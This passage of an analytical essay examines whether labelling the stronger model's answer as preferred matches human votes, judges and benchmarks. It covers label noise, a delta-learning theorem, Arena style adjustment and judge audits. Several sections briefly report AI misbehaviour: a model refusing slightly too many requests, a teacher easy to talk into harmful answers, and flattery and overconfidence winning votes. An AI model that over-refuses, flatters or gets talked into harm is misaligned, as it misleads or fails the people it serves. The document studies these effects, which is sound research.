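| Pair with one correct answer | Source label is wrong | Careless reader is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Only the correct answer is formatted | 2% | 27% |
| Both are formatted or both are plain | 27% | 27% |
| Only the wrong answer is formatted | 89% | 27% |

The reader's errors are the same in every row, so they weaken the preference for correct answers without replacing it. Like careless votes on Arena, random flips pull every preference towards 50%. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of labels flip, a chance $P$ that one answer is chosen over another becomes

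$$\varepsilon + (1 - 2\varepsilon)P$$

If fewer than half the labels flip, the answer that was more likely to win remains more likely to win. If exactly half flip, the labels contain no information, and if more than half flip, the preference reverses.

Random label flips also don't remove a bias towards style. If 20% of the source labels in the example flipped at random, the best-fitting scores would be 0 for a plain wrong answer, 0.22 for a plain correct one, 1.05 for a formatted wrong one and 1.45 for a formatted correct one. The gaps between scores all shrink, but the order stays the same, with formatted wrong answers still scoring above plain correct ones.

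More data makes up for random labelling errors. With 100 pairs in which exactly one answer is correct, the careless reader's labels give a correctness weight of 0.98 with a standard error of about 0.22. With 10,000 such pairs, the standard error falls to about 0.02. With source labels, more data also makes the formatting weight more precise, but the weight still settles at 3.04. *One Goal, Many Challenges* (2025), which proposes a way to train on unreliable preference labels, treats such "content-aware" noise as a separate problem.

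A developer can't use the overall rate of label agreement to distinguish the two situations. If 73% of labels are correct, the developer also needs to know whether the other 27% have something in common.

### A theorem about learning from two weak teachers

In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) give the best theoretical argument for source labels. They prove that a student model can improve by learning from the difference between two teachers, even if both teachers are worse than the student and many of the labels are wrong.

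Their proof concerns a simple kind of model. Each yes-or-no question is a list of $d$ random numbers, $x$. There is a hidden vector $\theta^*$, and the correct answer is "yes" when the inner product $\langle\theta^*, x\rangle$ is positive or zero. The student $\theta_0$, the better teacher $\theta_c$ and the weaker teacher $\theta_r$ are also vectors, and each answers by the same rule, using its own vector in place of $\theta^*$. A model's accuracy depends only on its angle to $\theta^*$. It falls from 100% at 0° to 80% at 36°, 70% at 54°, 60% at 72° and 50%, the same as guessing, at 90°.

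Both teachers answer each question, and the better teacher's answer is always the chosen one, even when it is wrong. Training raises the probability that the student gives the chosen answer and lowers the probability of the rejected one. When the teachers agree, these effects cancel. On average over all questions, a training step moves the student in the direction $\theta_c - \theta_r$, where $\theta_c$ and $\theta_r$ are the parameter vectors of the better and weaker teachers, scaled to length one.

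Each teacher's vector is partly truth and partly error. Write $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ for the cosines of the three models' angles to $\theta^*$, which measure how much truth each contains. Write $e_0$, $e_c$ and $e_r$ for what remains of each scaled vector after removing the part that points along $\theta^*$. Subtracting the weaker teacher from the better one leaves $\alpha_c - \alpha_r$ of truth, which is positive however bad they both are. It also leaves the difference between their errors, $e_c - e_r$. Training starts to improve the student exactly when

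$$\kappa = (\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) - \alpha_0 \langle e_0,\; e_c - e_r\rangle > 0$$

The part before the minus sign is the useful signal, which grows with the gap between the teachers and shrinks as the student gets closer to perfect. The part after it is the spurious signal. When the student's errors point in the same direction as the difference between the teachers' errors, this signal is large and training makes the student's mistakes worse.

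High dimension makes the spurious signal small. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two random directions are nearly always almost perpendicular, so their inner product is close to zero. In an example from Geng and colleagues, the student is 80% accurate and the two teachers are 70% and 60% accurate. If the teachers' errors point in random directions and the dimension $d$ is above 2,000, at least 90% of such teacher pairs improve the student. Typically, about 39% of the labels are wrong on questions where the two teachers disagree.

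The guaranteed improvement can be tiny, though. If all the errors in this example are exactly at right angles to each other, the student's accuracy peaks at about 80.2%. Roughly twice the training needed to reach that peak brings it back to 80%. With unlimited training it falls to about 57%, below both teachers, because the student ends up pointing along $\theta_c - \theta_r$, which consists mostly of the teachers' errors. For this reason, Geng and colleagues describe a "sweet spot" in training length. They acknowledge that tuning a language model is more complex than their setup.

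### How far the theorem applies

The assumption that errors point in random directions matters a great deal. In the same example, training stops helping once the cosine between $e_0$ and $e_c - e_r$ exceeds about 0.16. Random directions in 2,000 dimensions typically have a cosine of about ±0.02, so chance will almost never produce 0.16. But errors with a common cause could easily reach it, and real language models have many such causes, including overlapping training data and shared ancestors.

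An error the student shares with its teachers can be harmless. If both teachers make it to the same degree, it cancels in the subtraction, and if the weaker teacher makes it more, training reduces it. This is a reason to choose two teachers from one family, which *Dr. SoW* also recommends to limit differences unrelated to preference.

Training worsens a mistake the student already makes if the better teacher makes it more than the weaker one does. This can happen even when both teachers come from the same family, if a habit becomes stronger as the models get larger. For example, a student that overuses headings would learn to use even more if the better teacher used more of them than the weaker teacher did. Geng and colleagues suspect that one of their assistants became easier to talk into harmful answers because the larger of its two teachers was easier to talk into them than the smaller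 one.

The theorem also concerns a student trained directly on the pairs, with a simplified loss related to DPO. That student starts at 80% accuracy and keeps nearly all of it, because training stops before the teachers' errors build up. A new reward model starts without an established ranking of answers. If the student in the theorem started from zero, the average update would move it directly along $\theta_c - \theta_r$, and its accuracy would be about 57% no matter when training stopped.

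## Whether people prefer answers from more capable models

Early research on AI assistants gives evidence on both sides. Askell and colleagues (2021) gave language models of up to 52 billion parameters a prompt containing example conversations with a helpful assistant. People who compared the replies tended to prefer the larger models, and slightly preferred models with the full prompt to models with a shorter one. Kim and colleagues relied on this work when they labelled answers by model size.

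A year later, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI introduced InstructGPT in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They started from GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained to continue text from the internet, and fine-tuned it on answers written by people. They then trained a reward model on people's rankings of its outputs and used reinforcement learning to raise the scores that the reward model gave its answers. Raters preferred answers from the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to answers from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

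These findings are compatible because the comparisons differ. Askell and colleagues varied size and prompt among models with similar training, while Ouyang and colleagues compared a small model with preference training to a large one without it. The large model, GPT-3, had been trained to continue documents. Given a request to explain something to a child, it might continue with a list of similar requests. InstructGPT had been trained to answer the request, and readers notice that difference long before they notice the larger model's broader knowledge.

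Ouyang and colleagues also compared the two kinds of training in models of the same size, 175 billion parameters. InstructGPT won 85% of comparisons with GPT-3, and 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples of instructions being followed. Those win rates correspond to Elo gaps of about 300 and 156 points, so a better prompt closed roughly half the gap without further training.

A developer can easily avoid the InstructGPT reversal today by pairing only models that have both had preference training. Milder reversals are harder to avoid because developers vary in how much effort they put into making their models pleasant to talk to.

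### Benchmark scores and human votes

*Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models from Natural Language Processing* (Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues, 2025) compared 160 benchmark scores with human judgments of four Llama 2 Chat models, with 7, 13, 34 and 70 billion parameters. Paid annotators compared each model's conversations with those of GPT-3.5 on a seven-point scale. The data covered 11,291 single-turn and 2,081 multi-turn samples, with at least three annotators for each comparison.

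Scores on most benchmarks rose with the human scores. But on safety, and on prompts that tried to draw out dishonest or harmful answers, models with better benchmark scores did worse with annotators. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that more capable models may be easier to push into breaking rules, or that the safety evaluations may be poor. Human scores for language assistance (such as making a note to a neighbour friendlier) and for open question answering were unrelated to scores on most benchmarks.

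Four models from one family provide a weak test, though. If extra size improves both a benchmark score and the human scores, the two will correlate whatever the benchmark measures. Perfect rank correlations can also arise by chance, since two unrelated rankings of four models agree perfectly one time in 24. The study correlated 160 benchmarks with 55 categories of human judgment, so about 370 of the 8,800 rank correlations would be perfect even if no benchmark were related to human judgment.

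Schaeffer and colleagues report that three underlying dimensions account for the whole table of correlations, but data from four models can't produce more than three, so this result doesn't show how many dimensions human preference has. They also predicted each model's human scores from its benchmark scores, after fitting the relationship on the other three models. The predictions were generally close, but the researchers caution against reading much into this because the sample is small.

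A study of more varied models found a weaker but still substantial relationship. In *From Benchmarks to Skills*, Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) tested 60 models on 44 tasks. They reduced the results to eight "skills" using factor analysis, which looks for tasks on which the same models tend to do well. Arena had ratings for 13 of the models. The average of the eight skills had a Spearman correlation of 0.73 with those ratings, where 1 means two rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. A plain average of the task scores correlated more strongly, at about 0.86.

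If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.73 means that about 77% of pairs of models are in the same order on both lists, and 0.86 means about 84%. Both correlations are uncertain because there are only 13 models. A rough 95% interval for the first is 0.3 to 0.9.

These percentages describe pairs of models, but a source label can be wrong about a vote even when the models are in the right order. Suppose a benchmark average picks the more popular of two models 84% of the time, and the more popular model wins 64% of votes in every pair. Source labels based on the benchmark then match $0.84 \times 0.64 + 0.16 \times 0.36 \approx 60\%$ of votes, compared with 64% for labels based on actual popularity. The true loss would probably be smaller than four percentage points, because a benchmark is most likely to misorder models that are nearly equal in popularity, and either label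 would match about half the votes for those pairs.

Maimon and colleagues also compared models' skills with their Arena ratings. General language understanding and factual knowledge of fields such as medicine correlated strongly with the ratings. Graduate-level reasoning correlated weakly, and so did precision, meaning exact agreement with a source text or a number. The ability to judge whether one sentence follows from another, which the factor analysis had grouped with avoiding social bias, appeared to lose models votes.

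Maimon and colleagues suggest that voters reward fluency, brevity and apparent confidence over qualities that take effort to check. That may be right, but few people ask graduate-level physics questions on a chatbot website, so the votes may simply not reflect how well a model answers them. Maimon and colleagues accept this explanation for long-document comprehension, where the correlation was also reduced, and their data don't rule it out for reasoning.

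The best single predictor of Arena ratings was HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. Its correlation with the ratings was about 0.97, but it was the best of 44 candidates on 13 models, so the correlation is probably due in part to luck. A benchmark chosen this way will probably have a lower correlation on new models.

### Votes and capability among the models of late 2026

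IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary from a Chinese technology news site, gives Arena's text leaderboard for 23 to 29 November 2026. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527 points (±10), followed by two more Gemini 4 models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 was tenth with 1,501, and Claude Opus 4.8 was 30th with 1,482.

By the Elo formula, the leader is expected to get 54% of votes against the model in tenth place, which is 26 points lower, and only 56% against the model in 30th place, which is 45 points lower. A developer who labelled Gemini 4 Carbon's answers as better than those of Claude Opus 4.8 would therefore contradict about 44% of voters, counting each tie as half a vote.

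HK01's *最新AI模型排名出爐 Gemini力壓GPT登頂 DeepSeek跌出三甲* (2026) reports the November results of SuperCLUE, a Chinese capability benchmark that tested 19 models. Its total score combines programming as an agent, mathematical reasoning, handling very long inputs, following exact instructions and avoiding invented facts. Some of these models also appear on Arena's text leaderboard or its web development leaderboard, where voters compare web pages and apps built by two models. The October ratings in the table below come from IT之家's *Arena 公布新一轮 AI 大模型周榜* (2026), an earlier edition of the same weekly summary.

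| Model | SuperCLUE total | Arena text rating | Arena web development rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 73.62 | 1,520 | |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 71.76 | 1,493 or lower | 1,745 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 61.46 | 1,483 | 1,683 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 58.95 | | 1,659 |
| GLM-5.3 | 50.66 | 1,478 (October) | |
| MiMo V2.6 Flash | 36.40 | | 1,637 |
| MiMo V2.6 Pro | 34.57 | 1,480 (October) | 1,629 (October) |

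For the models in the table, the web development ratings follow the SuperCLUE order exactly. Qwen 3.8 Max (version 0902), which was left out of the table, is an exception. It scored below GLM-5.3 on SuperCLUE, but its web development rating of 1,673 put it above DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

The text ratings follow roughly the same order, but the differences are much smaller. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 27 points more than MiMo V2.6 Pro on SuperCLUE, but their text ratings are three points apart, well within the margin of error. Gemini 4 Argon's SuperCLUE total was more than twice that of MiMo V2.6 Pro, but its October rating was 45 points higher, which gives it an expected 56% of votes between the two. On web development, GPT-6.1 Sol led MiMo V2.6 Flash by 108 points in November, which gives it an expected 65% of votes.

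One likely reason is that SuperCLUE's tasks resemble web development more than ordinary conversation. Voters can also see whether a web app works. A casual question may have many good answers, and a model that ranks low on capability can often give one.

GPT-6.1 Sol ranked much higher for capability than for preference. It came second of 19 on SuperCLUE, but no OpenAI model is in the top 15 in a copy of the text leaderboard on Arena's own site, which has the same leading scores as in late November. The difference in rank exaggerates the difference in votes, since only 34 points separate first place from 15th. A similar pattern appeared in earlier months and with another OpenAI model. GPT-6 Astra joined the text leaderboard on 11 September, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). In IT之家's October edition, Astra was second on web development but outside the top ten on text. In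 August, when the leaderboard covered 394 models and 7.9 million votes, Mehr News' *رتبه بندی مدلهای هوش مصنوعی* (2026) put OpenAI's best text model in 18th place.

Newer versions of a model don't always win more votes either. Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026 with a focus on agentic coding and multi-step reasoning, is 21 points behind Claude Opus 4.6 on Arena's text leaderboard. A source label that favoured Opus 4.8 over Opus 4.6 would be wrong slightly more often than right. Opus 4.7 scores higher than Opus 4.6 on Epoch AI's combined capabilities index (156.3 against 155.6) and is two points behind it on Arena, but both differences are too small to mean much.

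The effect of extra reasoning on votes is less consistent. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown*, another leaderboard based on votes, lists five Claude models both with and without a "thinking" mode, in which the model reasons at length before answering. The thinking version ranks lower for four of them, but only by one or two places. OpenAI's gpt-5-chat, tuned for conversation, ranks 8th, while GPT-5 with medium reasoning effort ranks 24th. Arena's voters slightly prefer extra reasoning. The high-effort versions of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 each score seven points above the ordinary versions, which corresponds to about 51% of votes. Most voters apparently can't tell, or don't mind, whether Claude thought for longer.

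### Adjusting votes for style

In the summer of 2024, GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, ranked near the top of Chatbot Arena. Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* says nobody would expect it near the top three in a ranking of peak ability. The article reviews some of its contests with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and reports that GPT-4o-mini had a distinctive style full of lists and line breaks, while Claude refused slightly too many requests.

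The organisation that ran Chatbot Arena tried to measure how much style mattered. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) adds style to the Bradley-Terry model, so that the outcome of a vote depends on the two models' scores and also on how the two answers look:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\Big(\theta_A - \theta_B + \sum_k \gamma_k z_k\Big)$$

Here $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ are the models' scores, $z_k$ is the difference between the two answers on style feature $k$, and $\gamma_k$ is that feature's weight. The features are length in tokens and the numbers of headings, lists and pieces of bold text. A single regression estimates every $\theta$ and $\gamma$ from the votes. It can separate the models' scores from the effects of style because a model's answers vary in length and formatting from prompt to prompt.

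For length, the difference is $(l_A - l_B)/(l_A + l_B)$, where $l_A$ and $l_B$ are the answers' token counts. Dividing by the sum measures the gap relative to the answers' total length. A 20-token gap gives 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500 tokens, but 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20 tokens. LMSYS then rescaled the features to make their weights comparable.

Length had a weight of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. If the rescaling gives each feature a standard deviation of one, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer than the other answer wins 56% of votes between otherwise equal models. That equals an advantage of about 43 Elo points, more than the gap between first and 15th place on the text leaderboard in late 2026.

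The adjustment moved some models a long way:

| Model | Rank on all prompts, before and after | Rank on hard prompts, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6, 4 | 2, 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6, 6 | 4, 3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6, 11 | 4, 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6, 18 | 5, 13 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16, 10 | 14, 7 |

The two small models fell and most of the large ones rose, so the adjusted ranking looks more like a capability ranking. This suggests that style explained part of the mismatch between capability and votes in 2024. A developer who made source labels from the unadjusted ranking would have marked Grok-2-mini's answers as better than Claude 3 Opus's.

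The regression adjusts only for features that someone has measured. This first version leaves out tone and words associated with refusal, though LMSYS say they could add the refusal words. Any votes that Claude lost by refusing therefore still count against its score.

The weights also depend on which other features are in the regression. When LMSYS left length out, the weight for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111. Answers with lists tend to be longer, so the weight for lists then included some of the effect of length. The weight for length may likewise include the effect of something unmeasured. LMSYS give the example of an answer that explains its reasoning step by step, which makes it both longer and better. Adjusting for length would then remove some of the effect of real quality along with the effect of padding. LMSYS describe the analysis as observational and say they want to run randomized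 trials.

Arena has kept adding features since. In May 2026 it began counting votes from direct chats that it had turned into contests between two models. According to its changelog, voters in these contests favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one they had been chatting with, so Arena added a feature for each bias. Someone who looked only at the ratings could have missed both biases.

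### Llama 4 Maverick

When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it announced that an experimental chat version had scored 1,417 on LMArena (now Arena), which put it in second place. The version that people could download was different. LMArena said publicly that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the experimental version for human preference. LMArena also published more than 2,000 of that version's contests and added the downloadable version to the leaderboard, where it ranked around 32nd.

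Later that month, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended the style regression to emoji and tone. A language model sorted answers into five tones, from very negative to very positive. One very positive answer, to a question about which actor owned a dog named Kirk, called the question "delightful", named James Dean, and went on to describe his love for the dog, with emoji throughout. After the adjustment, the experimental Maverick and Grok-3 dropped in the ranking, while the plainer Claude 3.7 rose.

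Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time in the raw votes, but they may also be longer or come from better models. In the regression, which accounts for both, the weights for tone are small, from −0.043 for negative answers to 0.029 for very positive ones, compared with 0.238 for length. The weight for emoji is close to zero.

The two Maverick versions shared a name and a release, so a label based on model family would have ranked them equally, but votes put them 30 places apart. The versions may have differed in more than manner, so this isn't a controlled experiment. The result fits the InstructGPT finding that training for preference affected votes more than a hundredfold difference in model size did.

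### Predicting one person's choice

A rating, adjusted or not, describes a model's average over many votes. Prolific, a company that recruits people for research and AI evaluation, has tried to predict individual votes. In its HUMAINE project, a person talks to two anonymous models about any subject, then compares them on four qualities and picks an overall winner. Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE* covers data up to June 2026, with 51 models, 23,707 people in the UK and US, and 50,769 votes that picked a winner.

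Prolific measured each conversation's length, structure, hedging and flattery, had a language model grade its quality, and trained predictors on the results. The best predictors correctly predicted which conversation the rater preferred about 66% of the time. Having a language model read both conversations and pick one changed accuracy by about one percentage point, even when the model could see the rater's past reasoning. A predictor based on sentence embeddings, which represent what a text is about, reached 59%.

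People's choices were easier to predict when one model had clearly done better. In those cases, the measured difference in quality was more than twice as large. When the two conversations were similar in quality, the features were little help in predicting the person's choice. This supports using wide gaps for source labels, as does the Elo formula, but the gap here is between two conversations rather than two models.

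Labels based on a leaderboard would need a gap of about 115 rating points between two models to match 66% of votes, and the top 30 models on Arena's text leaderboard span 45 points. The 66% figure doesn't limit how often source labels can match votes, because source labels use the models' identities.

The 66% figure also doesn't show how much of human preference is unpredictable. Prolific says it would have to give the same people the same comparisons twice to find out, and it hasn't done so. It points to a factor analysis in which one factor explains 65% of the variance in people's ratings, and suggests the match with 66% is probably no coincidence. That seems doubtful, because a share of variance and a share of correct guesses are different quantities, and random guessing already gets 50% of the picks right. Prolific also sells access to human raters, so it has a commercial interest in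 the conclusion that software can't replace them.

Other attempts to predict preferences have also had limited success. *Overview of the Preference Prediction Task at the ELOQUENT 2025 lab* (Mikhailov, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition to predict annotators' choices in 1,242 comparisons. Annotators could prefer either answer, call both good or call both bad, so random guessing scores 25%. The best result for overall quality was 49.6%, from the organisers' baseline, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with a simple prompt. The competing systems were small too, so larger models might do better. One of the organisers works at Toloka AI, which also sells human data.

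Prolific also estimated what helps an answer win, adjusting for each model's general strength much as the style regression does. Being one standard deviation better at achieving the user's goal multiplied the odds of winning by 1.28, and more flattery multiplied them by 1.12. Without the adjustment, the factor for flattery was 1.33, so its effect appeared more than twice as large.

In Prolific's study, greater length multiplied an answer's odds of being preferred by 0.96, a slight disadvantage, whereas LMSYS's weight of 0.249 corresponds to a factor of 1.28, an advantage. This could be because LMSYS analysed votes from people who chose to visit a website in 2024, while Prolific recruited members of the general public and had them judge whole conversations with newer models. Whatever the reason, a correction for length that fits one group of voters may be wrong for another.

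Prolific then recalculated its leaderboard to remove the advantage models gained from flattery, length and unfounded confidence. The new ranking correlated with the old one at 0.99, although Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from fifth to tenth. Style therefore distorted this ranking much less than it distorted Arena's in 2024. Prolific relied partly on a language model's judgments to measure style, so it may have missed some of style's influence.

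The project gives the most direct evidence that correct answers can lose votes. Reasoning models' individual answers received top marks for helpfulness, completeness and trustworthiness, but the models ranked in the bottom half for preference. Prolific's explanation is that the models come across as careful and clinical, while people prefer an answer that engages with them.

### Errors that raters don't catch

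People can vote for correctness only if they notice it. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had crowd workers, experts and language models judge machine-written answers that contained deliberate flaws. The judges rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. A reader can spot a grammatical mistake from the sentence alone, but not a false date. Asking for separate ratings of qualities such as accuracy improved the language models' evaluations, particularly on facts, but made no significant difference to the crowd workers'.

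Raters also respond to how certain an answer sounds. In Prolific's data, answers whose confidence better matched the evidence were slightly less likely to win, with 9% lower odds for each standard deviation of improvement in that match. A capable model that expresses justified doubt can therefore lose to a weaker one that doesn't. Mehr News reports that Arena added a separate factuality index to its text and search leaderboards in 2026. The index extracts checkable claims from answers and verifies them.

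The clearest comparison of experts with other raters comes from machine translation. In the 2021 study *Experts, Errors, and Context*, professional translators marked each error in a translation and rated how serious it was. Their ranking of translation systems differed substantially from one based on crowd workers' scores. The professionals also clearly preferred human translations to machine output, a difference the crowd workers largely missed.

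The same thing could happen with chatbots on difficult questions. If a stronger model's advantage lies in a proof or a drug dosage that most voters can't check, they will vote based on style, and the model's rating will understate how much better its answers are. A source label on such a pair may identify the better answer even if it contradicts the vote.

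## Whether judges and reward models prefer answers from more capable models

Developers use source labels to avoid paying people to read answers, so when they check the labels, they usually use an LLM judge. In three such checks, the judge was an OpenAI model whose judgments matched 54% to 81% of the labels.

### Three audits of source labels

Geng and colleagues took the 271,000 prompts used for Tülu 3, an openly documented assistant, and paired two answers to each. The chosen answer came from the 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model and the rejected one from the 1.5-billion-parameter model. GPT-4o then relabelled the pairs using the Tülu 3 developers' method, which scores both answers and chooses the one with the higher score. It chose the larger model's answer in 80.5% of pairs. Geng and colleagues had made three datasets this way and checked only the one that trained the best assistant,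 so agreement might be lower on the other two.

The second audit concerns computer code. In *CodePMP*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2024) had two DeepSeek coding models write programs from the same descriptions and labelled the 6.7-billion-parameter model's program as better than the 1.3-billion-parameter model's. GPT-4o's preferences matched 75.12% of these labels, compared with 71.56% of those in CodeUltraFeedback, a more expensive dataset labelled by a judging model.

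Yu and colleagues take this as evidence that the size labels are clear and consistent, but the two datasets contain different answers. If CodeUltraFeedback has more pairs of nearly equal quality, GPT-4o would disagree with its labels more often, even if they were made carefully. Yu and colleagues also don't report how many pairs GPT-4o judged. With 1,000 from each dataset, a difference of 3.6 percentage points could be due to chance. Running the programs would test the labels more directly, and Yu and colleagues suggest using execution results in future work. Length probably explains little of the agreement, because the chosen programs averaged 194.5 tokens and the rejected ones 189.9.

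The third audit covered a dataset that many developers had already trained on. Intel's Orca DPO pairs contain about 12,900 prompts, each with a chosen answer from GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 and a rejected answer from Llama 2 13B Chat. In January 2024 Argilla, a company that makes data-labelling tools, objected that the labels were based on the assumption that the OpenAI models always gave the better answer. Argilla shuffled the order of the answers and had GPT-4 Turbo score both. According to Argilla's page for the revised dataset, GPT-4 Turbo preferred the chosen answer in about 7,000 pairs, gave equal scores in about 4,000 and preferred the rejected answer in about 2,000.

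| Audit | Stronger and weaker model | Judge | Labels the judge agreed with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geng and colleagues | Qwen 2.5 3B, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | GPT-4o | 80.5% |
| Yu and colleagues | DeepSeek Coder 6.7B, DeepSeek Coder 1.3B | GPT-4o | 75.1% |
| Argilla | GPT-4 or GPT-3.5, Llama 2 13B Chat | GPT-4 Turbo | about 54%, or 78% without ties |

The Orca result depends heavily on how one counts ties. About 15% of the labels were reversed, and another 31% recorded a preference where the judge had none.

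When every pair comes from the same two models, label agreement is the judge's win rate for the stronger model. GPT-4o therefore preferred Qwen 2.5 3B to Qwen 2.5 1.5B about as often as the Elo formula predicts for a 246-point rating gap. For the two coding models, the equivalent gap is 192 points. These gaps are several times the gap between first and 30th place on Arena's text leaderboard in late 2026, so neither audit supports using source labels for models with similar ratings.

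### How far a judge's agreement carries over to people

Geng and colleagues compare their 80.5% with an earlier estimate that GPT-4 agrees with human annotators about 65% of the time. They rightly call model size a surprisingly accurate proxy for GPT-4o's preferences, but this doesn't establish whether it is an accurate proxy for people's preferences.

Suppose a judge agrees with the size labels on 80.5% of pairs and with people on 65%, and nobody declares a tie. A size label matches a person's choice when the judge agrees with both or neither. If the two kinds of disagreement are unrelated, this happens on $0.805 \times 0.65 + 0.195 \times 0.35 \approx 59\%$ of pairs. Depending on how they are related, the share could range from 45.5% to 84.5%. The audit is therefore consistent with size labels matching people slightly less often than a coin toss would, or more often than the judge does.

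The 65% estimate is old, but newer judges don't match Arena's votes much better. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, used 4,000 Arena contests from 2025 in which the voter had picked a winner. Five judges from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google compared each pair of answers in both orders, and Han and Kim counted a verdict that changed with the order as a tie. They measured the judges' agreement with the voters using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa ranged from 0.05 for GPT-6 Luna to 0.30 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with a median of 0.22.

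These values are low partly because the judges could call ties and the voters in this sample could not. If voters picked the left and right answers equally often, the values imply that when the judges picked a winner, they matched between 54% and 70% of votes. Repeating a judgment doesn't help much. Flash-Lite gave the same verdict every time on the contests that Han and Kim had it judge repeatedly, so its disagreements with voters were not random errors.

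The strongest judges didn't agree most with voters either. Claude Opus 5.5 had a kappa of 0.20, while the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 had 0.27. Han and Kim suggest that larger models may put more weight on correctness and less on presentation, but they didn't test this. If they are right, a low kappa would partly reflect errors that voters don't catch.

An audit by a judge can also overstate how often people prefer the stronger model. Suppose people prefer its answer on 68% of prompts. The judge agrees with them on 90% of those prompts, but on the other 32% it picks the stronger model's answer 60% of the time, perhaps because that answer looks more polished. The stronger model's win rate under the judge is then about 80%, so the developer records a label agreement 12 percentage points too high. Yet the judge agrees with people on 74% of pairs, which would seem like a decent result.

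*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) found that when GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 acted as judges on data with real votes from Chatbot Arena, their raw win rates were biased, sometimes by enough to change the order of the models being compared. A correction based on human labels for 10% of the data brought the bias close to zero.

Using several judges is a weaker remedy, because judges tend to disagree with people on the same pairs. On the contests where Haiku 4.5, Luna and Flash-Lite all picked a winner, all three contradicted the voter 15.8% of the time, compared with the 3.5% expected if their disagreements had been independent. Careless voting must explain some of this, since three competent judges will all reject a bad vote. Han and Kim also describe an analysis by Arena in which twelve models judged 1,460 contests from 2026. When all twelve picked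 the same answer, the voter agreed only 60.6% of the time.

### Pairs from one model family

Yu and colleagues deliberately chose two models from the same family, DeepSeek. The larger model was better at all the kinds of coding work they compared. When they compared a strong and a weak model from different families, the two were almost level on some kinds of work, and the supposedly weaker model was ahead on others.

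The benchmark scores that Geng and colleagues published for their small models show the same contrast outside coding. Qwen 2.5 3B and Llama 3.2 3B both have much higher average scores than Qwen 2.5 1.5B, by 11.7 and 9.7 points. The leads are distributed very differently:

| Benchmark | Lead of Qwen 2.5 3B over Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Lead of Llama 3.2 3B over Qwen 2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 9.8 | 3.2 |
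| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 21.5 | −2.0 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 7.5 | −3.3 |
| Following exact instructions (IFEval) | 19.8 | 32.3 |
| Reading comprehension (DROP) | 17.4 | 34.4 |

Llama's answers are better on average than the smaller Qwen model's, so a developer would have some basis for labelling them as better. But on mathematics and programming problems where only one of the two answers was correct, those labels would probably be wrong more often than right, and more training data would reinforce the wrong preference on such problems.

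Choosing both models from the same family lowers this risk but doesn't remove it. Qwen 2.5 1.5B scored 14.1 on the reading comprehension test, below the 25.3 of the smaller Qwen 2.5 0.5B, although it did better on all ten of the other benchmarks. Geng and colleagues used these two models for one of their datasets. A developer can find such reversals with little effort by comparing the models on each kind of prompt before generating any pairs.

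### Benchmarks built from strong and weak models

Developers often judge a reward model by its accuracy on RewardBench, which Lambert and colleagues released in 2024. Its ordinary chat section has 358 pairs of answers. In 290 of them, one answer comes from a stronger model and the other from a weaker one, and the stronger model's answer is the correct choice. One subset pairs GPT-4 Turbo with Alpaca 7B, another pairs Llama 2 Chat 70B with Guanaco 13B, and a third pairs Tülu 2 DPO 70B with an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003. The other 68 pairs come from MT-bench and match a high-scoring answer with a low-scoring one.

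RewardBench's labels are more trustworthy than raw source labels because people verified them, but verification doesn't make the pairs typical. Suppose the stronger model's answer is better in 80 of 100 candidate pairs, and the checkers keep only those 80. A reward model that simply recognises the stronger model and prefers its answer will score 100%, although it would be wrong on 20 of the original pairs. High accuracy on such a subset shows that a reward model can tell a strong model's good answers from a weak model's bad ones, which it may do by judging quality or by detecting style.

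The difficult chat section, Chat Hard, is more likely to separate the two. Most of its pairs come from LLMBar, a test in which the rejected answer often reads well but responds to a slightly different request, so recognising polish does not help a judge or reward model choose correctly and may mislead it.

*CodePMP* reports how its code pairs affected results on these two sections. The paper calls the benchmark RMBench, but the categories are those of RewardBench:

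| Reward model | Chat, before and after | Chat Hard, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | 48%, 91% | 54%, 44% |
| Qwen2 7B | 50%, 94% | 50%, 54% |

After training on programs from a strong and a weak model, the reward models improved from about 50% accuracy on ordinary chat, the score expected from guessing, to nearly 100%. On difficult chat (Chat Hard), they stayed close to 50%. Yu and colleagues conclude that their method improves results consistently across tasks, but this is hard to reconcile with the ten-point fall in the smaller model's Chat Hard score.

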